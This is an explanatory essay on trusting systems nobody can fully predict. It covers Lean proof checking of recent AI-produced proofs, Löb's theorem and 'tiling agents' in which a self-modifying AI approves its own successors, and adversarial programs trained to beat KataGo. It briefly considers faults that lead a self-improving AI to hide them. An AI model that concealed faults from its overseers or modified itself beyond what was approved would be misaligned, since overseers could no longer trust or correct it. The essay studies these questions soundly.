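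A typical image-recognition network performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps on an image of fixed size, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about it, and in principle someone could test every image. But there are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels, far more than the number of cases for Dijkstra's multiplier. And nobody chose the weights to allow a short proof that covers every image.

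### Generating and testing

Checking each output avoids this difficulty, because the person who relies on the output needn't understand the program that produced it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, described the simplest version in "The Puzzle Principle", a section of *The Society of Mind*. A programmer can get a machine to solve a problem she can't solve herself, provided she has a way to recognise a solution. To design a bridge over a stream, for example, one part of the program generates every possible arrangement of boards and nails, and another part tests whether each arrangement spans the stream.

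Minsky stressed that exhaustive search is rarely practical. If there are a thousand ways to join two boards, there may be a million ways to join three and a billion ways to join four. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), he estimated that a full search of chess would involve about 10^120 move choices, too many for any computer. A useful program has to concentrate on promising candidates, using what its designers know and what it has found so far.

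Improving the generator makes success more likely, but it does not change what passing the test guarantees. An arrangement that passes spans the stream, whether it came from blind enumeration, an engineer or a neural network. Someone who runs such a program knows in advance that any output it accepts will have the tested property, but not what the output will look like or whether there will be one.

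Checking outputs also matters for large programs written entirely by people. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, observed that when a program grows through partly understood patches, its programmer "begins to hope instead of know". A good test gives her some knowledge of the outputs that pass it, but not of the others.

### Lean and the proofs of 2026

Mathematics suits this method unusually well, because a computer can completely check a proof written in enough detail. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by one of a few fixed rules.

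Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, "even" means "twice some whole number". The author writes the two numbers as 2m and 2n, gives m + n as the whole number for their sum, and cites the rule that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). The kernel checks that these steps prove the statement, regardless of how the author found m + n. If the author had given m times n instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

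AI systems have made it practical to write proofs in this much detail. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Claude's proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, while Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. De Millo and colleagues had argued that nobody would ever produce full formal proofs for serious mathematics, partly because the proofs would be so long.

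Wiles had already shown how to prove Fermat's theorem, but no person had managed to prove the conjecture VP ≠ VNP before Claude did in November 2026. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate the permanent, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies the picks together, and adds up the products for every possible set of picks. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. For the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, Gil (2026) calculates a permanent of 450 and a determinant of 0 in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*.

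A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products. There is a quick way to calculate the determinant without going through them all. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut using only additions and multiplications. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), nobody in over forty years had proved that the permanent of a table with m rows needs more than roughly m² log m operations. Claude proved that the number of operations needed eventually outgrows every fixed power of m.

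Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, describes a 70-page paper with Claude as its only author, along with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considered the advance far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. So nobody could have predicted the argument, but anyone who trusts Lean's kernel and has read the formal statement can rely on the result without having predicted it.

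In early December Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space. An operator here is a rule that sends each point to a point in the space, respects addition and scaling, and never stretches distances beyond a fixed factor. The problem was whether every operator must keep some smaller flat piece of the space within itself, apart from the single point zero, as a spinning globe keeps the line through its poles in place. Claude constructed an operator that keeps no such piece within itself.

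The audit site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof and ran it through three checkers written in different programming languages (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). All three accepted it. The auditors found no uses of "sorry", the word that lets a Lean author leave a gap in a proof. They also tested one checker by withholding an axiom that the proof needs, and it correctly rejected the proof. Two papers from 2023 had argued that no counterexample exists. Mathematicians can now conclude that both are wrong before anyone has located the mistakes.

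The kernel is itself a program, so people need a reason to trust it. A proof system like Lean's cannot fully establish its own soundness, a limit closely related to Löb's theorem. People trust the kernel because it is small, many people have read and used it, and independent checkers give the same results. De Millo and colleagues would recognise this as a social process, but people have to go through it only once because the same kernel checks every proof.

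### What the checker leaves open

Lean checks the statement that someone wrote, which may not be the one they meant. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always produces a list in order. A program that replaces every number with 0 does this too, so she also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Minsky's test for a bridge is similarly incomplete, since a plank that spans the stream may still break when someone steps on it.

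Changing one word in the formal statement of the invariant subspace problem can change what a proof of it establishes. Mathematicians had found operators of the required kind in the 1980s, but in Banach spaces, a wider class than Hilbert spaces. If the formal statement had mentioned only a Banach space, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of a known result. The auditors therefore traced every definition and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert space. They also deleted the condition that the flat piece be "closed", meaning that it includes every point its members approach. This made the statement false, and Lean rejected the proof.

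People can also take a correct theorem to mean more than it does. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) warns that the proof does not settle the more famous P versus NP question, which concerns ordinary computers and not just additions and multiplications. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the result OpenAI proved about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was narrower than the company's announcement. The Lean version of the proof could not have exposed the difference, because nobody had put the announcement into Lean.

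De Millo and colleagues made the general point in 1979 that what people want from a program starts out as an informal idea, so the step from there to a formal specification must itself be informal. That step is short for a theorem that fits in a sentence but much longer for the payroll of the French national railways, which they said needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They also feared that a proof would make designers careless, and cited a programming language whose creators left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified.

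A checked proof also doesn't show that anyone understands the argument. 张 reported that by 26 November, no mathematician had worked through all of Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP. For the invariant subspace problem, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation within days. People can know that a theorem is true without understanding its proof, but mathematicians need that understanding to adapt the method to another problem.

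### Tasks without a checker

Minsky called a problem well defined if there is a systematic way to decide whether a proposed solution is acceptable. Few tasks that people give AI systems meet this standard. Whether a diagnosis is right depends on facts about the patient's body, and no formal statement contains all of them. A person who asks for a letter to a grieving friend may recognize a good one without being able to write down a test for it. Other tasks have a test, but its result comes too late. Minsky noted that nobody can wait for a remote outcome when they need to know now whether to try something.

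People can often tell which of two letters is better, and this is enough to guide a search. But as Minsky pointed out, a comparison alone does not define a goal, and the better of two letters may still be one that nobody should send.

A human reviewer can stand in for a formal check, but an imperfect check gives much weaker assurance, for the same reason that a number that passes one round of the Miller–Rabin test may well be composite. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good proposal and one in 10,000 bad ones. If a program generates a million proposals and only one is good, she will accept that one and about 100 bad ones. If half the proposals are good, she will accept about one bad proposal for every 10,000 good ones. How far she can trust the proposals she accepts therefore depends on how often the program is right, which a designer usually has to estimate by statistical testing. With Lean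 she would not need that estimate, because the kernel accepts no invalid proofs.

Designers can still check the parts of a task that they can define. A bank can prove that its payment program will never transfer more than £500 a day, whatever AI system sends the instructions. This limits how much a customer can lose in a day, but the proof can't show that she wanted any of the payments.

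## An AI that approves its own successor: attempts at a formal theory

People can trust Lean's kernel because they can check it from outside. Suppose instead that an AI system designs a more capable successor, or rewrites its own code, and must decide by itself whether to run the result. Vinge's principle implies that it can't work out everything the successor will do, since if it could, the successor would be no more capable than it is. Deep Blue's makers faced the same difficulty, but this designer is a program that reasons by fixed rules, so whether those rules could ever justify its decision is a mathematical question.

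In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title term for reasoning about a thinking system, especially one similar to the reasoner, without predicting its exact outputs. The system can be the reasoner itself. For example, a chess program that could reflect on itself would not spend another minute thinking if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing, but it can't know the thoughts before it has them.

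Suppose the agent controls a dam, and its goal G is that water never spills over the top. The agent can't list everything its successor will do ("open gate 3 on Monday") and check each item, so it has to prove a general statement: for every action b, if the successor does b, then G holds. Yudkowsky's rule is that the successor's actions may appear only inside general statements of this kind.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate why this is harder than ordinary program verification. Engineers could prove that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war and invents strategies nobody has considered would be a different problem.

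### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve successors much like themselves, as one tile in a pattern follows another. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only after proving that the action leads to its goal, G. It does the proof in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic.

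Agent 1 considers building Agent 2, which follows the same rule and uses the same T but runs faster and finds longer proofs. The obvious argument for building it is that Agent 2 will do b only if T proves that b leads to G, and whatever T proves is true, so whatever Agent 2 does will lead to G. The argument mentions no particular action, as the rule requires, but Agent 1 must carry it out inside T, where the step from "T proves it" to "it is true" fails.

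The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write T ⊢ P for "T proves P", and □P for the arithmetical statement that a proof of P in T exists. Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. This follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if P is provable, then P is true", and let T′ be T with the added assumption that P is false. T′ then proves that T does not prove P. If T does not prove P, adding the assumption that P is false creates no contradiction, so T′ also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, T′ is therefore inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves P.

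Let P be "opening gate 3 leads to G". To trust Agent 2 with gate 3, Agent 1 must prove that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only if T already proves P. The same is true for every other action, so Agent 1 would have to do Agent 2's work in advance, with a separate proof for each action. Its designers also cannot add an axiom to T asserting that everything the enlarged T proves is true. That axiom would imply that if the enlarged T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem the enlarged T would then prove 0 = 1.

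Agent 1 can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, and let T2 extend T1 in the same way. Suppose Agent 1 uses T2, Agent 2 uses T1 and Agent 3 uses T0. Agent 1 can prove that everything Agent 2 does will lead to G, including building Agent 3, because Agent 2 acts only on proofs in T1 and the axioms of T2 state that whatever T1 proves is true. Agent 2 can approve Agent 3 in the same way. But Agent 3 can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

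A higher starting point only delays this. An agent that began with T1000 and rewrote itself once a day would reach T0 in under three years. Each generation might be faster than the last, but it would have fewer axioms to reason from.

The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces it to the ability to form sentences about an agent's beliefs, combined with three assumptions about those beliefs: the agent believes every theorem, believes whatever follows from its other beliefs, and, when it believes something, believes that it does. Many logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and philosophy include all three assumptions. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the difficulty.

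### Ways round the obstacle

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* illustrates the obstacle with a toy problem. Someone either offers a program X some chocolate or shows it the code of another program, Y, and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if every program in every possible chain of successors, starting with X, accepts the chocolate.

Suppose X accepts Y exactly when arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X would then accept a copy of itself, but it would also accept a program that refuses chocolate. If X accepted such a Y, X would not be a winner, so the statement would be true because its premise is false. Since X accepts Y only if the statement is provable, arithmetic proves that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, so X accepts the bad successor.

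Counting steps avoids this. X accepts Y only if arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. A copy of X still passes, but a program that refuses chocolate fails because it loses at the first step, which X never does. X can't lose in one step, so no successor it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two, and so on. X is therefore a winner, provided that what arithmetic proves is true. An outside observer can grant that assumption, but X can't prove it.

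The method also needs a goal whose failure would be visible at some definite step. Suppose the goal is to press a button eventually. An agent that trusts its successors too much can put this off because the next agent will do it. The next agent can reason the same way, and no agent ever presses the button. Logicians who work on these agents call this the procrastination paradox.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) changes the definition of a good program instead. A program is good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in the same sense. An agent that accepts only provably good successors can then accept itself. It only has to prove that each successor will come with a proof of goodness, not that all later proofs will be correct. The author calls the method brittle. It rejects a seemingly harmless program that requires a proof that a proof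 of safety exists.

According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. One can build such a sequence from systems S1, S2, S3 and so on, each of which contains arithmetic. The extra axioms of S1 state that whatever S2 proves is true, unless the number 1 encodes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. The extra axioms of S2 state the same about S3 and the number 2, and so on. Checking a single number is easy, so each agent can do the check and then trust the next agent. However, by an argument like the one for Löb's theorem, every system in the sequence proves that set theory is contradictory, which hardly any mathematician believes. An agent using S1 would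 expect a program that searches for such a contradiction to find one eventually.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* offers an easier solution, in which the second agent can think but not act. The first agent then judges individual recommendations and never has to grant general permission. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The designer gives up much of what they wanted, however, because the less capable agent has to approve every action.

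### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues gave up certainty and presented an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove or refute. Someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π might reasonably give a 10% probability to its being 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the axioms, and a perfect reasoner would be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

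The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow process keeps proving theorems, which settle some of the bets. The traders are all the betting strategies that a program can calculate reasonably fast. A *logical inductor* is any method of setting prices that no such trader can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. If the price of "this digit is 7" stayed at 30 cents for digit after digit, and a tenth of the statements came true, a trader who sold one share each time would gain an average of 20 cents a share and the total profit would grow without limit, so the price must move towards 10 cents.

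Garrabrant and colleagues derive a form of self-trust from this one requirement. Roughly, a logical inductor gives a statement a probability of at least about 90%, conditional on later giving it at least 90%. Agent 1 needed a reason like this to accept a later reasoner's conclusions before knowing what they are.

The result also holds for paradoxical statements, such as "the price of this statement on day n will be below 80 cents". Traders who expected a price below 80 cents would buy the share, because it would be sure to pay, and traders who expected a higher price would sell. The price settles so close to 80 cents that no trader using a fast strategy can predict which side it will fall on.

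A logical inductor also learns to expect that no proof up to any given length, however large, will reveal a contradiction in arithmetic, but it never becomes certain that this holds for proofs of all lengths.

These results describe what happens in the long run, without a useful limit on how long that takes, so an agent's probabilities may still be badly wrong when it must decide whether to run a successor. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it doesn't choose actions. The later reasoner it trusts is also the same algorithm after more computation, not a new design.

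In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that do choose actions, by picking the one with the highest expected value. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that knows its later decisions will follow the same rule has no reason to change any of them, although it doesn't know what they will be. One very strong assumption is that the agent estimates the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew the choice, or else overestimates it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and admit that it comes close to breaking Vinge's principle. They also assume that each self-modification can change only one decision.

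### Does anyone need a proof?

The main objection to this research is that nobody trusts a reasoner because of a proof. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that people trust their own judgement, to the extent that they do, because they have seen it work. An AI that shares its designers' values and is as good at estimating as they are could estimate how good it would be to run a successor, just as it estimates other things. It could also treat the successor's opinions like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that other evidence can outweigh.

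Small risks can add up over many rewrites, however, as they do across the parts of a large program. If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault, a system that goes through 1,000 of them will probably acquire one. Christiano answers that a system need not go through that many. Ten rewrites that each raise productivity by 30% would make it almost 14 times as productive, with a total risk of only about 1%. Older versions could also watch the new ones at work. He accepts that the most worrying faults are those that make a system hide them, but expects these to be rare.

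Soares and Fallenstein think real agents are unlikely to run on proofs, but they defend proof-based agents as the best formal model available in the abstract of a 2015 report, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they worked.) Their fuller defence is an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position. Claude Shannon's 1950 account of searching the tree of moves described an ideal that no computer could carry out in full, but programmers could see from it what a practical program was approximating. A theory of trust between agents might likewise clarify what ordinary evidence about a successor has to establish. They add that similar obstacles appear in some early probabilistic logics, so replacing proof with probability doesn't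 automatically remove them.

Christiano is right about practice, and the theory still lacks a foundational contribution like Shannon's. Demski and colleagues write that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice. But Christiano's argument assumes that the agent can estimate the value of a successor about as well as people can. If people are poor at judging systems much more capable than any they have observed, an agent with the same skill will be poor at it too. Löb's theorem rules out one way of avoiding those estimates, which is using a method of reasoning to certify itself, but it doesn't make the estimates worse.

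Programs that modify themselves now exist. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which can change its own rules only by supplying a proof accepted by Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. The proof must show that everything that worked before still gives the same result. One accepted change lets the expression (2 3 4), which previously meant nothing, produce 24 by multiplication, while 1 + 2 remains 3. The kernel rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The standard for accepting changes can also change, but only with approval from the level above, so no level has to certify its own reliability. People still have to trust the kernel, and because the proof covers only the old behaviour, it can't show that a new feature is a good idea.

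In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) relied on tests instead. Their agent, a language model with programming tools, edited its own code, and its score on a random sample of problems from a standard software benchmark rose from 17% to 53%. This is good evidence that the edits helped on problems of that kind. In *On The Statistical Limits Of Self-improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that a change can improve an agent's performance now while weakening the conditions under which what it learns from examples carries over to new cases.

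## Go-playing networks: learned players that usually win

Decades before anyone tried to prove theorems about successors, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned to play better than he did. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reports that this took only 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Samuel gave the program the rules, a general aim and a list of features of a position that might matter. He did not tell it how much each feature should count, or even whether it should count for or against a player.

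The programmer chose the features, but the program learned those weights from games. Suppose it gives itself 10 points for each piece it is ahead and 1 point for each extra move it has available. Move A would put it one piece ahead but leave it with two fewer available moves than its opponent, for a score of 8. Move B would leave the pieces level and give it four more available moves than its opponent, for a score of 4, so it plays A. It then compares its scores with the results of past games. If players with more available moves won more often than the scores implied, it might raise the weight of each move from 1 to 4. Now A scores 2 and B scores 16, so it plays B.

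### The dispute of 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, took these programs as a warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that learning programs showed originality and that their makers no longer had completely effective control of them. He worried most about speed. People might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. If nobody can interfere with a machine once it has started, its makers need to be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. For example, a machine trained on war games might win on points but leave its own country destroyed.

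Samuel replied in the same journal that September. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

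Samuel was right that his program aimed to win at draughts because he had written it to. But he described the correct weights as "unknown and unspecified" in his paper, so in the ordinary sense he had not put them in. They followed from the rules, the games and the learning procedure, much as a 39-digit product follows from its two factors. Wiener was right about this, and also that an aim can resemble the intended one without matching it. But he exaggerated the loss of control over draughts programs, since Samuel could switch his off at any time and risked only losing a game.

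Wiener also noticed that learned draughts play was clumsy at the end of games because the programs used the same strategy throughout, and a strategy that suits a crowded board may not suit a nearly empty one. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* judges that Samuel's program never lived up to its billing. Its fame still left the false impression that draughts was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

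### How AlphaGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Samuel had chosen the features his checkers program used to rate positions, but nobody knew a simple way to rate a Go position, comparable to counting the pieces in chess. Experts can often tell who is ahead without being able to reduce that judgement to a formula.

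DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to make this judgement. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability, and DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players. Its value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, and learned from the results of games the program played against itself. Later programs such as AlphaZero and the open-source KataGo learn from self-play alone.

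The program combines these networks with a search that adds one position to the game tree at a time. At each branch, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average chance of winning the search has found so far for the move, and P is the policy network's probability for it. N is the number of times the search has visited the current position, n is the number of those visits that continued with this move, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, it uses the value network to estimate the chance of winning and includes that estimate in the averages for the moves that led there.

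Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 50%, 80 visits and an average of 0.55, so it scores about 0.61. Move B has a probability of 5%, 4 visits and an average of 0.52, so it scores 0.62 and gets the next visit. If B turns out to be better than it first looked, it will get more visits. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

DeepMind's engineers wrote this search and set its goal, which is to win by any margin. They did not write down what makes a position promising. That knowledge is in the network's weights, and it can have surprising gaps. ELF OpenGo, another program of this type, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Yet *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that the program often mishandled ladders, a common pattern that beginners learn.

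### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which some commentators thought was a mistake. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the probability of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. Its search selected the move anyway, and AlphaGo won the game.

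The figure estimated how likely a person was to play the move, so it didn't measure how good the move was. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo had also given a probability of about one in 10,000, and AlphaGo answered it badly. According to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% after the mistake, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. Lee won that game and AlphaGo won the other four.

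Knowing the criterion did help people make sense of AlphaGo's play. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), mostly written before the fourth game, that AlphaGo had no reason to build a large lead. It would choose a nearly certain win by half a point over a likely win by 20, so the board could look even to experts while Lee's chances were shrinking. Yudkowsky also laughed at professionals who believed they had spotted mistakes. He argued that if an expert prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, people should conclude that the expert misjudged one of the moves.

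After the fourth game he added that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that a few of its stupid-looking moves really were stupid. The presumption in favour of the stronger player still holds for most moves, as it did with Deep Blue, but it fails in positions that the network misjudges. A spectator who can't tell which positions those are doesn't know when to stop relying on the presumption.

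### An opponent built to beat KataGo

By 2022 KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary started with random weights and practised against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it started to win. It learned only from its own side of the games. Its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run that network on any position, but they didn't give the adversary access to the network's weights.

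The first adversary exploited the way Go games end, which is when both players pass. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's area, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. Because these wins could be dismissed as a dispute over scoring, the researchers barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

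They trained a second adversary against the repaired version, and this one exploited a weakness in KataGo's play itself. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A human operator watching the estimate would see it fall too late to intervene, which is the problem Wiener described with fast machines.

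KataGo plays far better than any person when it makes 4,096 visits per move. At that setting, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo. With 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Searching further helps less than one might expect because the search evaluates every new position with the same value network. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe in nearly all of them, the average of its ratings will be wrong too.

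The adversary plays Go so poorly that even amateurs beat it. By the chess rating formula, a player who scores 97.3% against KataGo should be about 620 points stronger, and an amateur should have almost no chance against such a player. The three players cannot be ranked on a single scale, because KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo.

"KataGo wins" was therefore true of the opponents in its track record but not of this one. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. But that record came from people who were trying to play good Go. KataGo had nothing like the random bases that protect the Miller–Rabin test from an adversary, so an opponent could steer it into the same kind of position game after game.

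KataGo can meet such an opponent in practice, because anyone who plays Go well can now exploit the weakness. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and it required free access to KataGo's network. But Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the ring to beat several other leading programs.

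### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. Later versions easily beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against those versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One won 65% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, at 4,096 visits per move. KataGo's developers added positions from that attack to the training, but another adversary, which made larger rings, still beat a network from May 2024 in 56% of games at 65,536 visits per move.

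They also found a weakness unrelated to rings, involving Go's ban on moves that would repeat an earlier position. The adversary set up situations in which KataGo gave away two stones and then needed to recapture one, but the recapture would have repeated a position. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo had trained under the rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Supplying the rule evidently didn't ensure that the network would learn to use it well in every situation.

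As a second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, using less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

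The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. In KataGo's type of network, each unit draws on a small neighbourhood of the board, so the network might rely on misleading local clues when it judges whether a large ring of stones is safe. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a different design, a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They now suspect that the cause is self-play, because a program that only plays its equal may never face an opponent that exploits its misjudgement of rings, and so training does little to correct it. If they are right, the engineers gave KataGo the correct aim, but the training games were too narrow to teach it everything the aim required.

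All the networks in that study date from May 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how today's versions would do. The study found that training against any one fixed attack works well and takes little compute. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely, but its designers would need some reason to believe that the collection was complete.

The strength of the tests also matters. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes tests on models that generate moves in a board game. Deep Blue's makers knew from its design that its moves would be legal, but these models have to learn which moves are legal. The researchers tried several ways of leading a model into an illegal move. The method that steered directly towards one was always the most successful, usually by a wide margin, while another did about as well as playing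 random moves. Someone who used only the weaker method could have mistaken its failure for evidence that the model knew the rules.

Guarantees are possible for some Go positions. In a life-and-death problem, the question is whether a group of stones can survive whatever the opponent does. A solver can prove that the group survives by finding an answer to every possible attack, and it avoids much of the search by showing that moves outside a certain zone make no difference. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* analyses 83 problems that such solvers settled on the full-size board. Testers can check a network against these proven answers, but only for those 83 problems.

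### Building what one does not understand

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that people should understand a problem before they build a machine to solve it. His essay "Artificial Addition" imagines people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators store sums of numbers up to 100, which experts typed in. Some researchers want to store more sums, others want bigger machines, and others propose neural networks that will learn to add without anyone knowing how. None of them tries to find out what addition is, although anyone who knew could build a machine that adds numbers of any size. "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," he concluded. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", from December 2008, he added that not knowing how a network solves a problem can't be the reason it succeeds.

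One reply is that machine learning routinely produces working programs that nobody understands, and this turned out to be right about Go. Nobody could explain how to judge a Go position, yet training produced a network that evaluated positions better than any person. Yudkowsky compared the builders in his parable to people shooting blindfolded at a distant target, but DeepMind's engineers could measure their progress by counting the games AlphaGo won. They also understood the rules, the search and the training method. Yudkowsky is still right that ignorance doesn't make a network work, but engineers can do without an explanation if they have a good way to measure success.

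Designers can't know from a network's track record whether it will play well in positions it has never faced, whereas someone who understands addition knows that the method works for numbers nobody has ever tried. The calculators in the parable answer "two hundred plus two hundred" with an error message, because the numbers are out of range. KataGo has no such message, and it reports a 99% chance of winning when it is about to lose its ring of stones.

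One reader of the essay compared building a general artificial intelligence to William Tell shooting at the apple on his son's head, where a near miss could be disastrous, and said that nobody should shoot until they understood enough to be sure of their aim. Another answered that Tell had become an expert by practising on less dangerous targets. Practice justifies confidence if the real target resembles the earlier ones. KataGo had trained on an enormous number of games against itself without learning to protect a ring of stones.

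In November 2008 James Andrix, commenting on "Building Something Smarter", compared two ways to build a maze-solving robot. Engineers could program a known path-finding method, or they could train a neural network over thousands of trials. He called the first "engineered-reliable" and the second learning. He wrote that a program could also learn the rules of chess without being told them, but asked when anyone would stake their life on its having missed nothing "obscure but important". Chess has a rule of this kind, the *en passant* capture, which lets a pawn take an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it. A program could watch many games without seeing this capture.

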